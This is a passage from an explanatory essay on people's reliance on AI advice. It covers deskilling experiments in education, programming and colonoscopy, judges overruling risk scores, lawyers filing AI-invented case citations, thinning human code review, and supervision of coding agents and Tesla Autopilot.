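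A follow-up online experiment suggested that people found a banker's involvement reassuring, but gave no sign that they thought it made the advice more accurate. The reassurance was good for customers because the advice was fairly good. If the AI had been poor and the bankers had approved its recommendations without checking them, the same reassurance would have led customers to lose money.

### Does experience protect people?

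Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong advice, but it may also make people reject right advice. Among Dell'Acqua's recruiters, 72% said they had considerable experience in hiring. Compared with similar recruiters without AI, each group made more right decisions by the following number of percentage points:

| Advice | More experienced | Less experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate | 3.1 | 0.4 |
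| 85% accurate | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Perfect | 10.9 | 16.8 |

Only the more experienced recruiters did better with the 75% system than with the 85% one, so the main result comes from them. With the perfect system, they were slightly less accurate than the less experienced recruiters (about 84% against 87%), apparently because they trusted their own judgement even when the instructions gave them good reason not to. But Dell'Acqua doesn't test whether the two groups responded differently, and the less experienced group had only 49 people spread over four conditions.

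The pattern was different in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where experience made a large difference only when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and then mostly for the very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced radiologists scored 24.8% on the images with wrong suggestions, only five points more than inexperienced ones. The very experienced may also have been more reluctant than the others to follow right suggestions, but this wouldn't necessarily lower their scores, because they could reach more of the right answers without help.

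Wrong advice may mislead experts less either because they spot the error or because they give all advice less weight. An expert who gives all advice less weight also benefits less from correct advice. The radiologists' results fit the first explanation better, while the recruiters' results when the advice was perfect fit the second. Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians, so giving all advice less weight may be common in medicine too.

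People with less skill often gain more from correct advice. On the shoe task, the consultants who had done worse on an earlier test without AI improved the most with GPT-4. Less skilled people may also need the most help when the advice is wrong, as the least experienced radiologists did. A hospital could reasonably give a junior doctor the same AI as her senior colleagues but have one of them review the cases where she changes her mind because of it. This depends on the senior doctors still being able to spot the AI's errors, a skill they may lose if they rely on it themselves.

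## Studies that take the AI away again

Testing people only while they have the AI can't show whether they keep their own skill, because good advice hides any decline. Some researchers therefore let people work with AI for a while, then take it away and test them again.

People's scores usually fall when the AI is taken away. The fall alone doesn't show harm, because they have just lost a useful tool. To detect harm, their scores have to be compared with those of people who never had the AI. If the two groups score the same, the AI helped while people had it but had no lasting effect. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes two earlier studies with roughly this result. In one, Wiles and colleagues called AI an "exoskeleton" for consultants doing data science, because the consultants lost their new abilities when they lost the AI. If the former AI users score lower,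 they have either lost some ability or missed learning that the others got from practice.

### Two chatbots in mathematics classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, according to FutureEd. One group practised mathematics problems with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used a tutoring version that gave hints without directly giving away the answer, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Both versions used GPT-4. A third group practised without AI. All three groups then took a test without AI.

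| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | About the same |

The percentages are relative, so if the students without AI averaged 60 marks on the test, those who had used the ordinary chatbot averaged about 50. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both chatbots were a great success. Even the tutoring version, which more than doubled practice scores, taught students no more than they would have learned by working alone.

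Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The students don't seem to have noticed the harm. Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

The researchers decided who got which chatbot, so the better results with the tutoring version can't simply be due to keener students asking for hints. The later studies are weaker on this point.

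### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* reports that the work has since passed peer review. In the first two experiments, people worked through 11 or 12 increasingly difficult practice problems with fractions. Half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone the same three test problems. The third experiment tested reading comprehension, with five practice questions and three test questions. Sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, and people could skip any problem.

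With the AI, people solved more of the practice problems than the control group and skipped fewer. In the test, the order was reversed:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

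The first experiment is weak evidence of any loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but anyone with the AI could solve three without being able to do fractions. Exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. If the groups were alike at the start, the AI group kept about 44 people who would have been excluded without the AI. If those 44 solved none of the test problems and everyone else in the AI group did as well as the control group, the AI group would average 56%, almost exactly its real score.

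Liu and colleagues recognised this problem, and in their second experiment they selected people with a short test before anyone had access to AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, though it was still larger than chance would easily produce (p = 0.019). Each person had three test problems, so a six-point gap means about one extra failed problem for every five or six people.

The evidence that people gave up more easily is mixed. The difference in skipping was clear in the reading experiment but could be due to chance in the second fractions experiment (p = 0.24). Skipped problems counted as wrong, but skipping could account for at most about half of the gap in scores in each experiment. Payment was fixed, and people lost nothing by skipping. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle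 don't find out what they can do, but they didn't test either explanation.

The control group had also just worked through the practice problems by hand, seeing the solution after every mistake, and one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared among them. Much of the gap may therefore come from practice the AI users missed, rather than anything they lost by using AI. In the second and third experiments, only the control group's instructions encouraged people to take their time, which could have made that group more persistent.

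After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. (The first column of scores follows from the changes that Liu and colleagues report.)

| Use of the AI | People | Solved before | Solved in the test | Skipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
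| No access (control group) | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

Only the people who asked for answers did worse than the control group, while those who asked for hints did about as well. But people chose how to use the AI, and the 37 who ignored it (third row) scored 12 points higher than the control group, although neither group used AI. The 37 must have differed in some way that the three easy problems at the start didn't reveal, such as how much they cared about doing well. Those who asked for hints may have differed from those who asked for answers in the same way.

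In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. Some of that difference may have existed before anyone asked for help.

### Learning to program with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The programmers knew about the quiz in advance but had also been told to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

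All 26 people with the assistant finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without it. The group with the assistant was only about two minutes faster on average, which could be due to chance. On the quiz, that group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper itself reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

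Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
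| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. But the groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have been struggling already. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim that the approach caused the difference.

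People who still learned while using the assistant saved less time than they could have. The fastest group learned little, while the three groups that learned most took 22 to 24 minutes, compared with about 25 for people without AI. An employer who sets tight deadlines is in effect asking employees to work the way the fastest group did.

The largest gap in the quiz was on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. People without AI had more practice at it because they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with the assistant. People also need debugging skills to check code that an AI has written. A novice who relies on the assistant now may be worse at spotting its mistakes later, even if nobody ever takes it away.

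This trial measured what people failed to learn in an hour, not the loss of a skill, because nobody knew Trio beforehand. They took the quiz straight afterwards, so we don't know how much either group would remember a month later.

It is also hard to keep the group without AI from using it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of that group used AI anyway, and stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then changed platforms and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other tools and required answers as fractions to discourage calculators, but this would not have stopped someone with a chatbot open in another window.

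It is hard to tell from finished work who has learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, points out that one programmer may use AI in place of practice and another to support it, and that their output can be the same while their skill differs. A test without AI can tell them apart. Recording brain activity during the work is a less direct method. Kosmyna and colleagues did this in 2025 with people writing essays, and reported that those who used ChatGPT had lower brain activity and built up a "cognitive debt". Liu and colleagues point out that the sample was small. We would also expect lower activity when a tool does part of the work, so the finding is better evidence about effort at the time than about ability afterwards. The same is true of workers' own reports that they think less with AI.

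### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Unlike the students and programmers, who were still learning, a senior doctor might lose a skill she has had for years. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of such a loss among clinicians in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Four centres in Poland had introduced software that detects possible growths during a colonoscopy. The study covered 19 doctors, all experienced, and looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

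Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. Given the statistical uncertainty, the drop could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

This comparison can't prove that the doctors lost skill, because other things may have changed over the same months. For example, if more of the earlier patients had come because of worrying symptoms, the doctors would have found more adenomas then without being any more skilled. Age matters too. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference.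 Data from similar centres that had not introduced the software would have helped. If detection had also fallen by six points there, the software would be very unlikely to be the cause.

Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but stopped using it fully. A doctor who is used to a machine that points out growths might look less carefully on a day without one. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like, and Budzyń and colleagues wrote of a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour". The difference matters to a hospital because a reminder may be enough to restore attention, while lost skill takes retraining. Other evidence points the opposite way, including a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues that the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a "reassuring signal".

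### Comparing the savings with the later loss

A loss of skill doesn't by itself make reliance a mistake, because the person also saved effort. Suppose a doctor accepts AI advice on 100 tasks and saves 4 units of effort on each, or 400 in all. Her skill fades as a result, and if the AI later fails when she needs it, her lack of skill makes the failure worse by the equivalent of 10,000 units. Relying on the AI is worthwhile if the chance of such a failure is below 4%, the point at which the expected loss equals the 400 units saved. At 2% the expected loss is only 200, but at 5% it is 500.

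She may do better than either extreme by doing some tasks by hand. If ten of the 100 are enough to keep her skill, she still saves 360 units and avoids the later loss. At a 2% risk, this practice is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than 50 tasks. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, where skill depends on effort, users who plan ahead face the same kind of choice.

Fading skill can also do damage while the AI is still working. If the doctor misses more of the AI's errors and loses another 150 units over the 100 tasks as a result, her net saving drops to 250 and the balance point falls from 4% to 2.5%.

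As with a single decision, she may not bear the whole loss. If 9,000 of the 10,000 units fall on patients, she gains by relying on the AI until the chance of failure reaches 40%. She may also underestimate her own share, because the savings come with every task while the loss is uncertain and comes later. People who overestimate how much they have learned, as Bastani's students did, will also expect the loss to be smaller than it is.

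No experiment has yet produced real numbers for this calculation. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with months of use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. Experiments that measure learning have had at most about a thousand participants, while companies' records of AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of what people learned.

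### Skills that people may no longer need

Someone could argue that losing a skill doesn't matter if the AI will always be there to replace it. In the calculation, the chance of having to manage without the AI would then be close to zero. This argument works for the tourist with the translated menu, who would gain little by learning to read it. It is weaker if he moves to the country, or if he has a dangerous allergy and needs to know when the translation is wrong.

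The reply also fails when one skill is needed to learn another. Liu and colleagues argue that a child who doesn't understand fractions can't go on to algebra, even if a calculator can do the fractions. This is a strong argument about schoolchildren like those in Bastani's experiment, but it applies less to the people in Liu's second experiment, whose results counted only if they had solved at least one simple fraction problem without help. For them, giving up sooner probably matters more than being a little rusty at fractions, if it carries over to other work. We don't know whether it does, because the experiments tested people only on the kind of problem they had just been practising.

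Shen and Tamkin think AI makes some programming skills less important, but not others. They expect that remembering the exact form of a command will matter less as AI writes more code, and they left code writing out of their quiz. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to supervise the AI. If AI systems become much better than people at finding errors in code, the only reason to keep even these skills will be to handle the rare cases when the systems fail.

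For colonoscopy, the reply depends on the software being available at every examination. A doctor who sometimes works in a clinic without it still needs to find adenomas herself. Even with the software, she has to move the camera to bring adenomas into view, because the software can only mark what the camera shows.

Not everyone needs to keep every skill. A hospital could have a few doctors practise without AI and call on them when the system goes down. This would take less effort than keeping the whole staff in practice, but the hospital would need enough of these doctors to cover a failure in every department at once. It would also have to keep training new ones because, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators, later generations can't be expected to have the skills that earlier ones learned by working without automation.

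## Records and surveys of AI advice in everyday use

Court files, code repositories and crash reports show how people use automated advice when mistakes can have serious consequences. A wrong decision in court can put someone in jail or lose a client the case, whereas a laboratory participant who accepts a wrong answer might lose 10 cents. But nobody keeps these records to study reliance. They seldom include what a person would have decided without the advice, and they contain little about effort.

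### Judges who overrule a risk score

Many American judges receive a recommendation and a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, and they are free to ignore both.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, which shows that the advice still influenced them.

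The algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, and 83% went free before trial, so the judges and the algorithm disagreed mainly about whom to release, not how many. It is hard to tell who chose better, because nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so they all faced similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a score below a given level, and the misconduct rate among those defendants is close to what it would be if all defendants with such scores were released. Angelova and colleagues used the differences between judges to estimate what would have happened if each judge had released as many people as they actually did, but chosen them strictly by score.

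By this estimate, the judges' choices raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, which means roughly 750 more people missed court or faced a new arrest. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The typical judge relied too little on the algorithm, and other people bore the consequences. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to weak evidence, such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. But about 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, these judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, none of which the algorithm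 considered. A rule against overrides would prevent many mistakes but would also stop these judges from improving on the algorithm. The court can't easily exempt them, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

Judges may also overrule a score because they have other aims. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia's use of risk scores, which the state introduced in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Incarceration did not fall overall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

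Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12%, relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%. In the later published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

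Judges who accept that outcome for the sake of public safety will call the overrides under-reliance, but those who think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old will not. The bail study largely avoids this problem because the law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

### Recommendations as protection from blame

In June 2011, a new policy in Kentucky began recommending that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges already had the risk predictions, so the policy made it possible to test whether a recommendation affects them beyond the information it contains. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these defendants' cases with high-risk ones, for which the policy recommended nothing new. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases.

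Part of that rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the predictions, since the policy also required them to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions to the recommendation itself, among defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score.

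Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts the same change even if nobody blames the judge. The change could also come from judges saving effort, because a recommendation gives them an answer, while a risk level leaves them to choose one. The records can't distinguish between these explanations.

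Some of Virginia's results fit particularly well with the idea that risk scores protect judges from blame. For sex offenders, the state used the scores only to allow longer sentences, yet sentences still fell on average. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A low score may have made leniency easier to defend.

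Elections put more pressure on judges without giving them better information. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. As with the fake hotel reviews, people changed how often they followed the advice when the stakes were higher, but they did not get better at choosing when to follow it.

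Almog describes a study by Grimon and Mills in which an algorithm improved child protection workers' decisions about whether to send an investigator to a family. Managers encouraged the workers to consult the algorithm in team meetings, and training explained that it used the family's background, while only the workers had the details of the call that reported the family. A worker who knows this can overrule the algorithm because of details in the call, which is a better reason than a general feeling that it is wrong.

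### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Courts also provide the best-known examples of over-reliance. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that an AI invented, usually citations to cases that don't exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at 712 in late December 2025. According to the legal software vendor Vaquill, the count had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

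The count tripled in less than ten months, but it can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. Those 1,492 American cases would be 1.5% of 100,000 such filings, or 0.015% of ten million. The count could rise even while the average user becomes more careful, because more people may now use AI in court, and judges and opposing lawyers may be looking harder for invented cases.

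The database also misses many errors. According to its description, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in filings. It includes a case only after a court has written about the problem. An analysis by Stanford CIS therefore left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned about invented citations at a hearing, in a case where the court had not yet issued an opinion.

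UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Magesh and colleagues that found specialist legal research systems hallucinating at rates of 17% to 33%. These rates describe the systems' answers, so to work out how many errors reach a court, we would also need to know how often lawyers check those answers.

The individual cases are informative even without a rate, because the missing check was so easy. In one trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that when the court demanded an explanation, the lawyer's response contained another false citation. While that matter was pending, he filed a further brief with yet another. He said he had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself.

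If looking up a case takes three minutes and a lawyer's time is worth $400 an hour, checking all 60 citations would have cost him about $1,200. The court later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, so checking was worthwhile for him if it removed more than a 3% chance of such an order. He also had two warnings from his own earlier filings, so it is hard to defend his failure to check as a sensible way to save effort. His client fared worse, because the judge entered a default judgment, which decided the case against the client without a trial.

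The lawyer did try to check the work, but his method was poor because an AI reviewer can make the same mistakes as the first system. A search of a court database would have shown at once that the cases were missing. The judge objected only to his repeated failure to verify the results, not to his use of AI for research and writing.

Most penalties are smaller. A May 2026 entry in Charlotin's database records a $1,000 fine in California for one invented case. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that a lawyer in Canada had to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the country's highest such figure. Muyskens (2026) reported in *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations* that a federal court in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case and made him pay fees.

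A second reader doesn't always help. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware brief for which three lawyers were responsible. The local lawyer received it at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors, but the judge fined only the other two. The co-pilots in Skitka's study also failed to catch wrong prompts when they had their own work to do.

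### Code that fewer people read

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can read and comment on before someone merges it into the main version. Companies keep records of this process, so pull requests are one of the few places where researchers can see how people checked the work as well as how it turned out.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

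| | Early level | Latest level |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row, a rise to 2.09 times the early-2025 level, covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. AI probably explains only part of that rise. In their main analysis, which removes changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

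For every 100 pull requests the company had earlier, it now had 310, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Pull requests with written comments rose from about 39 to 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, but those that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Reviewers wrote about as many comments each as before, so laziness alone does not explain the change. The extra code mostly received a silent approval or no human review.

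Reviewers were also no more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, people reviewed the AI-authored ones just as often and left about 9% more comments on them. These also took about 20% longer to merge after their first review. The fall in checking therefore seems to be due more to an overlong review queue than to misplaced trust in AI. Part of it also came from the company's decision, late in the study, to let automated reviewers approve certain changes.

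Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence that the code did not suddenly get much worse, but we can infer little from them about how carefully anyone had reviewed it.

Developers revert a change only if it has a fault, someone notices the fault, and undoing the change is the best remedy. Suppose 2% of merged changes have a serious fault and developers notice and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 1%. If lighter review lets the share of faulty changes rise to 4%, but developers notice and revert only a quarter of them because fewer people know the code, the revert rate is still 1%. Problems that emerge slowly, such as a security hole or code that is hard to modify, may not lead to a revert for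 years.

The flat rate could also mean that skipping human review was a sensible saving, because the silent approvals had never caught much or the automated reviewers caught the same errors. To test this, the company could plant errors in a sample of changes before review, or have experts re-examine a random sample afterwards. It should also look at total reverts, since how often a service breaks may matter more to customers than the share of changes reverted. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level even though they became a smaller share of the work.

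Other records suggest that the decline extends beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with AI. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for code with AI and 46% for code without it. Because comments fell so far on both, overloaded reviewers are again a likely cause, though comments per line can also fall simply because changes get longer.

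Studies of open-source projects differ on how reviewers treat AI-written changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster than core members. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents got more comments than those from humans. Reviewers may look harder when they know that an agent wrote the code, or the agents' work may need more discussion, and comment counts alone don't show which.

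### Supervising agents and cars

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands and changes files as it works. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than less experienced users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so the change may not be growing complacency. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a better use of attention, since someone who approves a hundred requests probably doesn't read them all. But someone who only watches may not be able to stop a harmful action in time. The data don't include how many harmful actions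 each group let through, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

Over-reliance is easier to identify in driver assistance because investigators can often reconstruct what the driver could have seen. In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. The agency identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. Fourteen people died in these crashes. In 59 of them, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact, but most drivers braked or steered very late or not at all.

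The car acted unless these drivers intervened, so their failure is closer to complacency than to accepting a recommendation. But the case is a useful warning that high stakes are not enough to make people check. Looking at the road takes little effort, and the drivers were risking their own lives. Even then, people check only if they think the loss might happen, and after hundreds of uneventful trips they come to believe it won't.

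The agency also faulted Autopilot's design for giving drivers a great deal of freedom while doing too little to keep them engaged. Tesla had already issued a recall to add warnings, and the agency opened a second investigation into whether the recall was enough. Like the count of invented citations, the crashes don't provide a rate, so they show that inattentive supervision can kill people but not whether Autopilot caused more crashes per mile than ordinary driving would have.

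### What workers report about themselves

Surveys can cover work for which there are no records of AI use. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The workers also said their work had shifted from gathering information and writing towards checking and assembling what the AI had produced.

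A larger survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, also from 2025, covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who used AI, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. The 66% includes people who did this only once, even for something as minor as a suggested email greeting, so it doesn't show how much of the reliance was unwise. The 56% is more worrying, but it doesn't account for the mistakes that AI helped people avoid.

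Lee and colleagues found a link between confidence in the AI and less thinking. Confidence may make people think less, or people may feel more confident in the AI on easy tasks that need little thought. Workers also rated both their own confidence and their own thinking, so those who like to see themselves as careful may have adjusted both answers to match.

Self-report has a more basic weakness, because people may not notice they have stopped checking, just as Bastani's students didn't notice how little they had learned. A worker can report the errors she caught and perhaps those a colleague found later, but not those nobody has found.

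European law relies partly on people's awareness of their own habits. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, which it names. A 2026 amendment postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In Skitka's experiment, explaining automation bias to participants reduced how often they followed wrong prompts but did not reduce how often they missed events.
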